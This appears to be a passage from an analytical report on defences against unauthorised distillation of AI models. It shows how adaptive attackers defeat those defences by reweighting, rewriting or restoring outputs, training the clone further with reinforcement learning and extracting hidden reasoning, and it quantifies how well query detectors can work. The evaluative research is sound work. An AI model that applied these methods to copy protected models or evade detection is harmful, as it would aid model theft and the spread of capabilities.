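| ADS | −3.51; −0.216 | −0.83; −0.025 | +0.58; −0.002 |
| DOGe | +0.43; +0.038 | −1.07; −0.023 | −0.20; 0.000 |
| Trace Rewriting | −0.78; −0.052 | −0.34; −0.005 | −0.59; −0.006 |

ADS weakened the QEDKS clone, whose similarity to the target fell below zero, but barely affected the other two. DOGe slightly improved the QEDKS clone. Trace Rewriting lowered the accuracy of all three clones, but by less than a point each.

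Most of these differences could be chance. Given the number of questions in the six tests, the average has a standard error of roughly half a point, so the 95% margin for the difference between two clones is about 1.4 points. Comparing the clones question by question would narrow that margin but would not account for variation between training runs, which is unknown because each result comes from a single run. That variation may be substantial, since the benchmark reports two accuracies for SeqKD on clean answers from the Llama target, 61.10% in one experiment and 58.29% in another, without explaining the difference. Only the effect of ADS on QEDKS is larger than this 2.81-point gap.

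Liu and colleagues suggest that the effect of ADS depends on the attack because each method uses the answers differently. That may be right, but the training settings also differed. QEDKS used ten times SeqKD's learning rate and made about four times as many updates to the surrogate. Even without a defence, SeqKD's clone had a similarity of −0.019, so by this measure it hardly resembled the target and there was little imitation for ADS to disrupt. SODA started from SeqKD's clone, so it had the same problem. Running SeqKD again with the QEDKS settings would show whether it resists ADS or had learned too little to be harmed.

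The starting model probably explains some of the pattern too. With the same SeqKD settings, the Llama surrogate reached a similarity of 0.337. Like its target, it had already been trained to answer as an assistant, while the Qwen surrogate was a base model. Much of the Llama clone's resemblance to its target may therefore have existed before the attack.

The benchmark's main point still holds, that a defence can look quite different against different attacks, but these doubts limit what a provider can learn from its figures. Each experiment uses one target and one surrogate from the same family, and Liu and colleagues say the results may change with another pair. They ran ADS at only one strength. All the surrogates had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the attacks trained only a small set of added weights, using a method called LoRA. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, their setting trains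 about 131,000 added weights, equal to 0.8% of the number in the matrix. Savani and colleagues also used LoRA, but trained eight times as many weights.

Researchers tend to combine a small query budget with a small surrogate because both save money. An attacker who can pay for millions of answers can probably afford to train a much larger model on them, and neither the attack results nor the defence results cover that combination.

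## How much protection remains when the attacker adapts to the defence?

In most published re-tests, adaptation removes much of the protection that the original test seemed to show. The attackers in the last section used different surrogates and training methods, but nearly all were passive, meaning they trained on the protected answers unchanged. An adaptive attacker reacts to the defence, for example by repairing the answers, ignoring some of them or having another model rewrite them. The cleaning script that Libon and colleagues ran on text from antidistillation sampling (ADS) was a simple example. Researchers working on image classifiers met the same problem a few years earlier, and their results help to explain why some defences survive adaptation.

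### Poisoned probabilities

A defender has more to alter when a classifier returns a probability for every class than when it returns only a label. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2020) altered these probabilities to push the surrogate's training in the wrong direction.

Let y be the target's probabilities for an image x, and let fₖ(x; w) be the probability that a surrogate with weights w gives to class k. In ordinary training, each step moves the weights in the direction

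u(y) = Σₖ yₖ ∇log fₖ(x; w).

Each class contributes the direction that would make the surrogate more confident in that class, weighted by the target's probability for it. The defender returns altered probabilities ŷ that maximise the angle between u(y) and u(ŷ) while keeping the total change, Σₖ |ŷₖ − yₖ|, below a limit ε. The defender can't see the attacker's weights, so it has to calculate the directions on another network, which raises the proxy problem from the last section again.

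Suppose the target gives a picture a 60% probability of showing a cat, 30% a dog and 10% a truck. The defence might instead return 50%, 1% and 49%. A customer who only wants the label still gets "cat", but a surrogate trained on these numbers learns that the picture is almost as likely to show a truck as a cat, and very unlikely to show a dog.

An attacker can avoid the false 49% by keeping only the top label, but this also discards the resemblance between cats and dogs, which the surrogate would have learned from the undefended target. A defender could go further and change some of the labels, but customers would then get wrong answers. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), a paper on a label-only attack, reports that a stronger setting of prediction poisoning lowered the target's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.56% to 89.45%.

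Orekondy and colleagues report that their defence multiplied the attacker's error rate by up to 85, with minimal impact on legitimate users. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the undefended clone must have been wrong on fewer than 1.2% of the test items. That is a very easy task, and there is no reason to expect a similar factor on a hard one.

### Restoring the clean probabilities

Chen, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *D-DAE*, tried to undo the alteration instead of avoiding it. The attacker trains small classifiers and applies the defence to their outputs, which produces pairs of clean and altered probabilities. The attacker then trains another network on these pairs to turn altered probabilities back into clean ones, and runs the target's answers through it before training the surrogate. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the defence well enough to imitate it.

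*ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tested both adaptations against prediction poisoning on four image datasets: Caltech256 (everyday objects in 256 classes), CUB200 (200 bird species), and CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The attacker sent the target 50,000 images from other datasets and trained a clone with the same architecture as the target. The defence could change the probabilities by up to half the maximum possible amount, but it could not change the top label. The table shows the clones' accuracy. The D-DAE figures are from Tang and colleagues' own runs of that attack.

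| What the surrogate trains on | Caltech256 | CUB200 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean probabilities | 83.00% | 71.28% | 65.96% | 87.32% |
| Poisoned probabilities, unchanged | 66.20% | 49.90% | 59.37% | 83.61% |
| Top label only | 72.47% | 49.10% | 55.54% | 83.51% |
| Probabilities restored by D-DAE | 80.16% | 60.94% | 63.09% | 84.82% |
| Probabilities restored by partial Bayes | 82.80% | 71.16% | 65.25% | 87.20% |

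The defence looks good against a passive attacker, at least on the first two sets, where the clone loses 17 and 21 points of accuracy. An attacker who keeps only the labels regains six points on Caltech256 but nothing on the other three sets, where discarding the other information hurts the clone at least as much as the misdirection did. A tester who tried only this adaptation would have found the defence robust on three of the four sets. But D-DAE recovers between a third and five sixths of the lost accuracy, and the partial Bayes attack recovers nearly all of it.

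Tang and colleagues devised the partial Bayes attack. The guess at the clean probabilities with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all the clean lists that could have produced the returned one, or E[y | ŷ]. To estimate it, the attacker fills a table with possible clean lists, applies the defence to each, and averages those whose result matches the target's answer. A complete table would be impossibly large, so Tang and colleagues sampled only lists close to the true clean probabilities, which a real attacker doesn't have because the defence conceals them. The last row is therefore closer to an upper limit on this kind of recovery than to a forecast, and the D-DAE row is a better guide to what a skilled copyist could do.

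Adaptive testing also reversed the ranking of the two defences that Tang and colleagues propose. ModelGuard-W picks damaging probabilities on the assumption that the attacker will use them more or less unchanged. ModelGuard-S groups similar lists of probabilities and returns the same list for every member of a group. On Caltech256, the passive clone scored 56.02% against ModelGuard-W, the lowest of the seven defences compared, and 71.72% against ModelGuard-S, the third lowest. But the partial Bayes attack raised the ModelGuard-W clone to 80.83%, while no attack they tried raised the ModelGuard-S clone above 75.17%.

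An attacker can largely reverse what ModelGuard-W does. ModelGuard-S returns the same answer for many different lists of probabilities, so the attacker can't tell from the answer which list was the original. Returning only the top label has the same effect, but many more lists share each answer, and it protects about as well. The best clone against top-label-only answers scored 75.81%, from an attacker who queried several slightly altered copies of each picture and averaged the replies. ModelGuard-S has the advantage that customers still get a rough version of the probabilities.

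### The distillation game

Text is harder to restore than a list of probabilities, but an attacker can still choose which texts to learn from. Allouah and colleagues analyse this choice as a game between the provider and the attacker.

Write π_ref(y | x) for the probability that the undefended target answers prompt x with the reasoning trace y, and v(x, y) for how useful that trace is for training a surrogate. The provider releases a defended model, π_rel. The attacker turns its output into a training mixture, π_eff, by giving some traces more weight than others. The provider wants the average usefulness of the mixture to be low, and the attacker wants it to be high:

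min over π_rel, max over π_eff, of E[v(x, y)].

Each side has a limit, expressed as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The released model may differ from the original by at most ε, because it must remain useful to customers. The attacker's mixture may differ from the released traces by at most ρ, which is zero for a passive attacker. Even with a very large ρ, the attacker can't give weight to a trace that the target would never release.

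Allouah and colleagues prove that each side's best response to a fixed choice by the other has a simple form:

attacker: π_eff(y | x) ∝ π_rel(y | x) · exp(ηv(x, y)),

provider: π_rel(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(−λv(x, y)).

The attacker increases the weight of each trace by a factor that grows exponentially with its usefulness, and the provider makes useful traces rarer by the same kind of factor. The numbers η and λ determine how sharply each side adjusts, and they depend on ρ and ε.

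Putting the second formula into the first gives π_eff ∝ π_ref · exp((η − λ)v). If both sides measure usefulness in the same way, and the attacker reweights exactly as sharply as the provider suppresses, the two factors cancel and the attacker is in effect training on the undefended target's traces. In practice the cancellation will be incomplete, because an attacker with a few thousand traces can't recover a kind of trace that the defence has made too rare to appear among them. The two sides' measures of usefulness will also differ, since the provider has to estimate it on a proxy while the attacker can measure it on the real surrogate.

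The attacker in the experiments measures usefulness as

v(x, y) = −⟨∇L(θ), ∇log p(y | x; θ)⟩,

where θ stands for the surrogate's weights and L is its loss on a separate set of problems. The value is positive if a small training step on the trace would reduce that loss. This is the inner product from ADS with its sign reversed, and ADS approximates the provider's best response to it. Product-of-Experts (PoE) follows from a cheaper measure, log π_ref − log π_stu, where π_stu is the small stand-in student. With this measure, the provider's formula becomes π_ref^(1−λ) · π_stu^λ, a weighted product of the two models' probabilities.

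Suppose an attacker reweights a batch of four traces with values of 2, 2, 0 and −4, the last being mostly repeated nonsense. A passive attacker would give each a weight of 25%, making the average value zero, so to a first approximation the surrogate would learn nothing useful from the batch. With η = 0.5, the setting in the experiments, the four reweighting factors are e¹, e¹, e⁰ and e⁻², or about 2.72, 2.72, 1 and 0.14. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 41%, 41%, 15% and 2%. The average value rises to about 1.6 without any new requests or edits to the traces.

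### What reweighting recovered

Allouah and colleagues trained passive and adaptive surrogates on the same traces, with three runs of each. At the strengths in the table, both defences reduced the target's own accuracy from 87% to about 82% on GSM8K, and by less than two points on MATH. The last column compares answer-generation time with the undefended target's, first for GSM8K and then for MATH.

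| Defence | GSM8K, passive | GSM8K, adaptive | MATH, passive | MATH, adaptive | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 57% | 56.74% | 15.17% | 15.29% | 1 |
| ADS | about 34% | 51.50% | 8.96% | 13.45% | 2.93; 3.85 |
| PoE | about 39% | 49.46% | 9.00% | 12.92% | 1.64; 2.33 |

Against ADS, reweighting raised the clone's accuracy by half on both problem sets, or about 17 percentage points on GSM8K and 4.5 on MATH. Against PoE, the relative increases were 26% and 44%. If the attacker's gain is measured from a model trained only on final answers, reweighting reduces the share of that gain that ADS removes on GSM8K from about 43% to 10%, and the share that PoE removes from about 34% to 14%. Reweighting made almost no difference when the defence was off, so it was undoing the defences rather than improving training in general.

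The MATH results are weaker evidence than the matching percentages suggest. If the runs are independent, the rise for ADS is just below the 95% margin for three runs, and the rise for PoE is well below it. The GSM8K result is more reliable, partly because Allouah and colleagues generated new traces at slightly different strengths and found a similar gap.

That second experiment also tested a simpler adaptation, in which the attacker discarded every trace that contained characters from an unexpected writing system or the same token more than eight times in a row, and trained passively on the rest. This raised the clone's accuracy by 2.6 points against ADS and 5.5 against PoE. Reweighting the unfiltered traces did better still, by 15.7 and 12.7 points. Libon and colleagues had more success with cleaning, perhaps because their script cut out only the damaged passages and kept the rest of each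 trace.

Adaptive testing also changes which defence a provider should prefer. Against a passive attacker, ADS beats PoE by five points on GSM8K. Against an adaptive attacker, ADS does two points worse than PoE, a difference that could easily be chance. The choice then depends largely on readability, where PoE scored higher, and speed. An answer that takes the undefended model ten seconds takes about 16 seconds with PoE and 29 with ADS.

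Allouah and colleagues call the leakage they measured a lower bound. Their attacker doesn't select prompts, send further requests or rewrite any traces. A more capable attacker could do all of this as well as reweight, so their best attack would be at least as effective as reweighting alone. This argument is sound if the attacker has the same resources, including a set of problems with known solutions, which are needed to calculate v. Such problems are easy to find for school mathematics, but someone copying a model's legal advice might have nothing comparable, and reweighting might then recover less.

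Reweighting can't help the attacker if the defence has removed the reasoning from every trace. In its developers' tests, Trace Rewriting lowered a Llama surrogate's accuracy on GSM8K from 57.7% to 8.6%, while the target's accuracy rose slightly. Allouah and colleagues found that the median length of the developers' published traces had dropped from 240 words to two after rewriting. A defence like this may well withstand adaptation, for the same reason as ModelGuard-S, but customers no longer get an explanation with their answer.

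### Rewriting an altered style

Garbled text tells an attacker that something is wrong, and often where. The defence in *Antidistillation is Cheap* is supposed to make a model's reasoning harder to learn from while keeping it fluent and mostly correct. For each of four styles, the provider has the target answer 200 problems normally and again in that style. The provider averages the model's internal activations over each set of answers and takes the difference, which it scales to a vector v̂ of length 1. When a request looks suspicious, the provider adds this vector to the activations x at chosen layers while the model writes:

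x̃ = x + α‖x‖v̂,

with α between 0.03 and 0.1. One style reads like hurried notes and another is full of jargon. A third begins with a digression on an unrelated subject, and the fourth with a wrong approach that the model then corrects. The system picks a style at random for each request, so an attacker who repeats a prompt doesn't see one recognisable pattern.

The target was Google's Gemma 3 12B. On GSM8K, three of the four surrogates lost between 9% and just over 11% in accuracy, and the strongest, Qwen3-8B, lost 6% to 7%. Visible damage was rare. Of the answers, 0.5% contained repetition loops and 1% lacked a final answer, compared with 10.4% and 19.5% for ADS on the same target.

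The paper also reports tests with two adaptive attackers, which is more than most papers proposing a defence have done. The first attacker ran the traces through DIPPER, a paraphrasing model that replaces words and reorders sentences within a paragraph. Surrogates trained on the paraphrased traces were still degraded, which is plausible because paraphrasing rewords a digression without removing it.

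The second attacker had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct rewrite each trace, with instructions to keep every fact and calculation, delete anything irrelevant and use a plain, consistent tone. The instructions didn't mention any of the four styles. Surrogates learned easily from the rewritten traces. Those that had been full of digressions, false starts or jargon became good training material, apparently because they were long and gave the rewriter plenty of detail to keep. The hurried notes had less detail to begin with. If the tests had ended with DIPPER, the paper could truthfully have reported that the defence resists paraphrasing.

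This experiment lacks a baseline in which the attacker trains a clone on the rewriter's own solutions, without using the target. The rewriter is larger than the target and can presumably solve school mathematics problems without help, so that clone might have been just as good. The missing baseline matters less when the target is a frontier model, because no available rewriter would be as capable as the target. But a weaker rewriter might not understand an expert argument well enough to separate it from a plausible digression.

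### Do real attackers adapt?

*Antidistillation is Cheap* concedes that a copyist with a capable rewriter can substantially undermine the defence, but presents it as a cheap deterrent that raises the cost of copying. The copyist may also pay for a large collection of answers before discovering that they are poor training data. This is a serious reply to the demand for adaptive tests, because real copyists may be hurried, unskilled or unaware of the defence. A provider that loses money to many such people gains something from a defence that stops most of them.

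How much protection a provider gains from a defence depends on the easiest adaptation that works. Against ADS, a short script that deletes repeated text helps a great deal, and an attacker needs little skill to notice that the data is full of nonsense. Reweighting takes more skill, but only one person has to work out the method, and Allouah and colleagues have published their code. D-DAE is more demanding because the attacker has to know which defence the provider uses. Nobody outside the company could run the partial Bayes attack as Tang and colleagues did.

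The time needed for rewriting can be estimated from how long the target took to write its answers. On a single graphics card, the 12-billion-parameter target wrote 7,473 altered answers to GSM8K problems in just over two hours. If a 14-billion-parameter rewriter works at about the same speed, it could remove the style from all of them in an afternoon. At that rate, rewriting the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's allegations would take about 4,500 hours on one card, or less than three weeks on ten. Many of those exchanges were probably much longer than a school mathematics answer, so rewriting them could take several times longer. Even so, this seems very unlikely to stop an organisation capable of running 24,000 accounts.

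Adaptive tests can also be unrealistic, because they may assume a stronger attacker than the defence will face. Tang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the details of the defence, has unlimited queries and has enough computing power for any recovery method. A defence that fails under these conditions might hold for years against the people who try to copy the model. Tang and colleagues, like Allouah and colleagues, were also promoting their own defence, which gave them an incentive to find attacks that work better on competing defences. Their attacks are still real, but this incentive is a reason for other researchers to test ModelGuard-S and PoE.

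The passive and adaptive results therefore support different claims. The passive result for ADS on GSM8K indicates that someone who trains on the answers as they come will get a clone with about 34% accuracy instead of 57%. A provider could use this to estimate its losses to casual copyists, if it has some evidence of how common they are. The adaptive result indicates that an attacker can raise the clone's accuracy to about 52% just by reweighting, which is enough to refute a claim that ADS prevents copying.

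Neither figure supports the claim that a defence meaningfully raises the attacker's costs. To support it, the tester needs a measure like the query multiplier that also counts the computing time and skilled work needed to adapt. If the concern is a dangerous capability, the tester again needs to use the result for the strongest adaptation.

### Limits that hold for every attacker

However many adaptations a tester tries, somebody may think of another. A mathematical bound can cover all of them at once, as long as its assumptions hold. Tang and colleagues prove one for defences that alter a classifier's probabilities. Suppose the target has answered N queries about C classes. Let Y be the clean probabilities, Ŷ the altered ones, and Ỹ the attacker's reconstruction. For every possible method of reconstruction,

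E‖Ỹ − Y‖² ≥ (NC/2πe) · exp(2h(Y | Ŷ)/NC).

Here h(Y | Ŷ) is the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the clean probabilities remain to someone who has seen the altered ones. If it is large, no attacker can reconstruct the clean probabilities precisely, whatever their method or computing power. ModelGuard-S is designed to keep it large.

The bound limits how well an attacker can recover the original probabilities, but a clone can still learn a lot from imprecise ones. The best clone trained on ModelGuard-S answers for Caltech256 was 75.17% accurate, only eight percentage points below the clone of the undefended model. *Model Privacy* (2025) also takes a theoretical approach. It derives optimal defences against attackers whose strategy the defender may or may not know, and assesses worst-case guarantees for four kinds of learning algorithm, from nearest-neighbour methods to neural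 networks.

For defences that watch queries, such as PRADA, theory limits what the defender can achieve. Let P be the distribution of the queries that an ordinary customer's account sends, and Q the distribution for a copyist's account. For any detector that looks only at the queries,

share of copyists caught − share of customers wrongly flagged ≤ TV(P, Q),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. If the copyist's queries look exactly like a customer's, the distance is zero, and every detector flags the two equally often. Tang and colleagues make the same point informally when they object that detection works only if the attacker's queries have a different distribution from a legitimate user's.

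They also point out that several attackers can divide the queries among their accounts. The inequality shows how much this could help, because the distance for n independent queries is at most n times the distance for one. Suppose that a copyist's queries differ from a customer's by 0.0001 each, and that each account sends 670 of them, the average in the campaigns that Anthropic alleged. The distance per account is at most 0.067, so any detector that wrongly flags 1% of customers can catch at most 7.7% of the copyist's accounts.

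A detector is secure only if there is no set of ordinary-looking queries from which an attacker could train a good clone. Testing can't establish this, because it can show only that the detector catches the attacks in the tester's collection. The evidence from classifiers isn't encouraging for defenders. On Caltech256 without a defence, Tang and colleagues' attacker got a clone with 83.00% accuracy by sending natural photographs, and one with 63.16% by sending synthetic images built from a small starting set. The photographs, which produced the better clone, should also be less conspicuous, although they came from a different collection than the target's training data and a detector might still have noticed the difference.

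The inequality applies only to the information a detector uses. A provider that could link accounts through payment details or network addresses would judge millions of queries together, and the inequality no longer rules out reliable detection with that many queries.

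## Does the protection last if the attacker goes on training the clone?

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in its mathematics experiments, clones of a model with a moderate defence performed worse than clones of an unprotected model, but further training closed nearly all of that gap. Most tests would have missed this because they score each clone as soon as it has finished training on the target's answers. The paper found that all the earlier work it reviewed, including an evaluation by Anthropic, did the same.

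A company that wants a competitive model has little reason to stop training after imitating the target. Developers of reasoning models usually follow imitation with reinforcement learning, and the Chinese company DeepSeek went through this sequence three times to make its R1 model. The American think tank CNAS (2026) explains in its report on unauthorised copying that a model gains more from reinforcement learning if it has first learned from good examples. An attacker can get those examples from the target's answers.

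### How a clone improves without the target

Reinforcement learning (RL) of this kind needs tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming exercises with tests. The surrogate makes several attempts at each problem and the program marks them. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. In GRPO, the method used in these experiments, attempt i gets the weight

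Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/s,

where rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation over all attempts at that problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, every weight is zero (in practice, the program sets it to zero) and the surrogate learns nothing from the problem.

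Training a surrogate p_S to imitate a target p_T maximises the average of log p_S(y) over answers y generated by the target. If the attacker then trains the surrogate with RL, this maximises the average reward r(y) over answers generated by the surrogate itself. The provider can tamper with the target's answers but not with the surrogate's, so the defence can affect RL only through the state of the surrogate when RL begins.

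Suppose two protected clones both score 15% on a hundred hard problems. The first has a 15% chance of solving each problem. The second always solves the same 15 problems and never solves the others. An ordinary accuracy test can't distinguish them. But with eight attempts per problem, the first clone will produce at least one correct answer to about 73 of the hundred problems (1 − 0.85⁸), so RL will have correct answers to reinforce on most of them. The second will learn nothing, because its attempts at each problem either all succeed or all fail.

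Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, does distinguish them. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k at high k shows roughly which problems the model can solve at all. The researchers sampled 256 answers per question to estimate pass@k for k up to 128. RL raised pass@1 more than imitation did, but imitation raised pass@k more at high k. Imitation seems to let the surrogate solve new problems, and RL makes it solve them more reliably. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore argues that testers should judge defences by pass@k at high k as well as by pass@1.

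### Scores before and after reinforcement learning

The researchers used the same questions for both kinds of training so that they could compare the two, and no defence was active. In the imitation stage, the surrogate trained once on one answer per question. The target was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had gone through RL, except for the smallest surrogate, which learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The scores below are averages over GSM8K and two sets of harder competition problems, Minerva Math and MATH500.

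| Surrogate | Untrained | Imitation only | RL only | Imitation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |

The combination gives the best score for all five models, so an attacker who can afford both stages should use both.

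RL alone doesn't use the target, so it serves as a demanding no-target baseline. Imitation adds 26.6 points to Qwen2.5-1.5B compared with the untrained model, but an attacker who was going to use RL anyway gains only half a point by copying the target first. For Llama and Gemma, copying the target before RL still adds more than six points over RL alone.

Imitating the target can also help a clone more after RL than before it. Imitation alone improved Gemma by 2.9 points and left it behind the version trained only with RL. After RL, the version that had first imitated the target was 6.8 points ahead of the RL-only version. A tester who measured the clone only before RL might have concluded that the target was hardly worth copying.

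These results cast doubt on some of the baselines in earlier tests. On GSM8K, RL alone raised Llama-3.2-3B from 0.8% to 40.7%. Allouah and colleagues trained the same surrogate on final answers without the target's reasoning, and it scored 3.43%. The two experiments used different training questions and scoring, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a baseline near 40% would score about as high as their passive clone of the model protected by Product-of-Experts. If the attacker can use RL, the tester has to apply it to the baseline as well as to both clones.

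Two larger surrogates show how much can depend on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B reached 36.6% through imitation and 64.7% through RL. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was the only model to do better with imitation, at 84.7% against 79.3%. Before any training, it tended to write Python code and then invent the code's output. This often led to the right answer, so RL reinforced the habit. The target's answers contained no such code, so imitation removed it. The RL versions of both models came from earlier work, because the researchers lacked the computing power to run RL on models with more than 3 billion parameters. They therefore couldn't test the combination of imitation and RL on either model.

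### What happened to antidistillation sampling

The researchers then repeated the comparison with antidistillation sampling (ADS), using Qwen2.5-0.5B as the surrogate and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the target. At the three strengths tested, the defence reduced the target's own performance on the training questions by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original level. The researchers think even the 10% loss is probably too much for a commercial provider.

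Straight after imitation, the surrogates trained on protected answers did worse than the one trained on clean answers. After RL, the surrogates from the two weaker settings almost matched it and did better than a model trained with RL alone. The damage from the strongest setting lasted, but the target had become such a bad teacher at that setting that the result barely supports the defence.

This is good evidence that the early gap was temporary, but the choice of surrogate limits what it can show. In the table above, even without a defence, the target's answers leave this surrogate only 1.3 points ahead of RL alone, and nearly all of that lead comes from Minerva Math. The attacker gained little lasting benefit from the target, so ADS had little to prevent. Running the experiment with Llama or Gemma, where the target's answers add six or seven points after RL, would show whether ADS can remove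 a larger lasting benefit.

### Are approximate reasoning traces enough?

Many providers show only a summary of the reasoning, so the paper also tested whether a surrogate needs the exact trace or can work from an approximate one that has similar content and is based on what users normally receive.

In the first version of this test, the target was an open model whose full traces the researchers could read. They used Llama-3.2-3B as the surrogate, partly because earlier research had found that gains from RL on some Qwen models don't carry over to other families. Right after imitation, the surrogate trained on approximate traces did worse than the one trained on full traces. After RL, the two performed essentially the same, and both did better than a surrogate that had never learned from the target.

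The researchers found the same pattern with two commercial targets, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. They also tested Gemini Flash 3.6, but had no full traces from it for comparison.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* concludes that a defence is probably ineffective if it gives away enough information to reconstruct approximate traces. The pass@k results suggest that this is because RL can improve a surrogate even if the traces have taught it to solve a problem only occasionally. The provider could remove more information, but a researcher who asks for a proof needs the same steps that an attacker would train on.

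The conclusion is broader than the evidence, because all the experiments used small surrogates and mathematics problems. The main comparison also leaves out GSM8K, on the reasonable grounds that attackers care about harder problems. But the surrogate sometimes lost more of its ability on GSM8K when trained on approximate traces than when trained on full ones, so the two weren't equivalent on every kind of problem. The paper also makes an exception for defences that withhold whole subjects. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declines cybersecurity questions, which reportedly frustrated a rival that wanted to copy its skills in that field.

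### OpenAI's comparison

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes an internal study of the same question in a more dangerous field. To find out how much additional cyber capability exact reasoning traces would transfer, OpenAI trained copies of one pretrained model on a stronger model's work. Some copies learned from what users normally see, which includes final responses, reasoning summaries and the model's use of software tools. The others also learned from the exact reasoning traces.

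The training tasks were ordinary programming and defensive security, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. After the first stage of training, the surrogate with exact traces usually did better. After further training, it did better only at the largest amount of computing tested, and the other surrogate did better with less.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* identifies the further training as RL and the computing as the "inference" budget, which is what the finished model may use while it works on a task. A larger inference budget gives the model longer to think, which is a very different advantage from a larger training budget.

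Some shorter accounts leave out this condition. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* reports only the advantage after the first stage. The blogger O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, writes that exact traces were better after both stages but doesn't mention the computing budget. O’Shei also calls the RL stage "lightweight". If that is accurate, longer training might have narrowed or widened the gap.

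According to OKDIARIO, OpenAI concluded that hiding the reasoning may limit the transfer of offensive cyber skills. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since hidden reasoning is also harder for competitors to learn from. But the result is somewhat more credible because the protected information helps only under some conditions, which is less convenient for the company than a uniform advantage would have been.

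### When hidden reasoning still matters

In both studies, exact traces give the clone an advantage at first, and reinforcement learning reduces it. The studies differ on whether any advantage remains, which the length of the reasoning may partly explain.

In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) shortened the traces of two large open models to between 9% and 21% of their original length. Surrogates trained on the short versions wrote answers 3 to 19 times shorter, but training on the full traces gave the highest accuracy. If OpenAI's surrogates behaved similarly, the one trained on summaries would have reasoned briefly and done well on a small budget, while the one trained on exact traces would have needed a larger budget to benefit from its longer reasoning. This is a guess, but it would explain why the lead switched from one surrogate to the other.

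In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, the surrogates could write at most 2,048 tokens per answer, and their answers fit within that limit. This suggests that they never learned long chains of reasoning. Exact traces might matter most for such chains, which would help explain why the paper found no lasting advantage.

OpenAI's result at the largest budget matters most to a provider worried about cyberattacks, because a serious attacker can pay for more computing on a valuable target. A rival that wants to sell a cheap service would care more about the small budgets, where hiding the exact traces apparently gave no protection. However, OpenAI's comparison measures only what the exact traces add. A surrogate trained on the visible material could perform worse than one trained on the exact traces and still be good enough to be dangerous.

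Hiding the reasoning also makes the model less useful. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and often need it to notice that an automated process is going wrong. Hiding it becomes harder to justify as its lasting effect on clones shrinks.

RL, like the retries and reweighting in earlier tests, works best where the attacker can check answers easily. A program can check whether an exploit works in a practice environment, but checking a laboratory protocol may require someone to carry out the experiment. The damage a defence does to the clone might therefore last longer on laboratory protocols, though neither study tested this.

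RL also takes more computing power than any other part of training after pretraining, so some copyists will do only a little of it. A tester can score both clones at several points during RL and report how much extra training the protected one needs to catch up. If it needs twice as much, the attacker has to spend more on computing, even though the final scores are the same. If it catches up early, before an attacker would normally stop, the defence adds almost nothing to what that attacker spends.

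## Can a count of blocked attacks stand in for a trained clone?

A count of blocked attacks can't replace a trained clone unless the tester also knows how the clone's quality depends on what the attacker obtains. An attacker makes attempts, gets text from those that succeed, and trains a clone on that text. A company can count the attempts, the successes or the text without training a clone. Training clones is slow, especially when reinforcement learning follows, and AI companies mostly publish figures from the earlier steps.

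The number of attempts is the easiest measure to collect but the least informative, because it is the same whether the attempts succeed or fail. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users, and notes that OpenAI called the attempts "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate.

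### What OpenAI and Anthropic counted

In November, OpenAI published success rates for automated attackers that tried to recover the reasoning a model had written while answering an earlier prompt. Their average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable. IT之家 reports that the results pool six attacker models.

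The attackers adapted to the system's responses, which makes the test more convincing than one with a fixed list of attacks, but neither press account gives the number of attempts or how much of a trace an attacker had to recover for an attempt to count as a success. An average of 0.2% could mean that every attack works once in 500 tries, or that one attack in 500 works every time. In the second case, an attacker who found the working attack could use it until OpenAI noticed. Pooling results can also hide differences between attackers. If one of the six models succeeded 1.2% of the time and the other five never did, the average would still be 0.2%.

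If every attempt has the average chance of success, an attacker who wants reasoning from earlier requests needed about two attempts per trace before the changes and needs 500 now. But an attacker can choose the easier target. Before the changes, that was reasoning from earlier requests, with a success rate of 54.0%. Now it is reasoning from the current request, at 0.9%. The best available success rate therefore fell by a factor of 60, compared with 270 for earlier requests alone. Collecting 10,000 traces at 0.9% would take about 1.1 million attempts. OpenAI would presumably ban many of the accounts involved, so the success rate may understate how hard extraction is.

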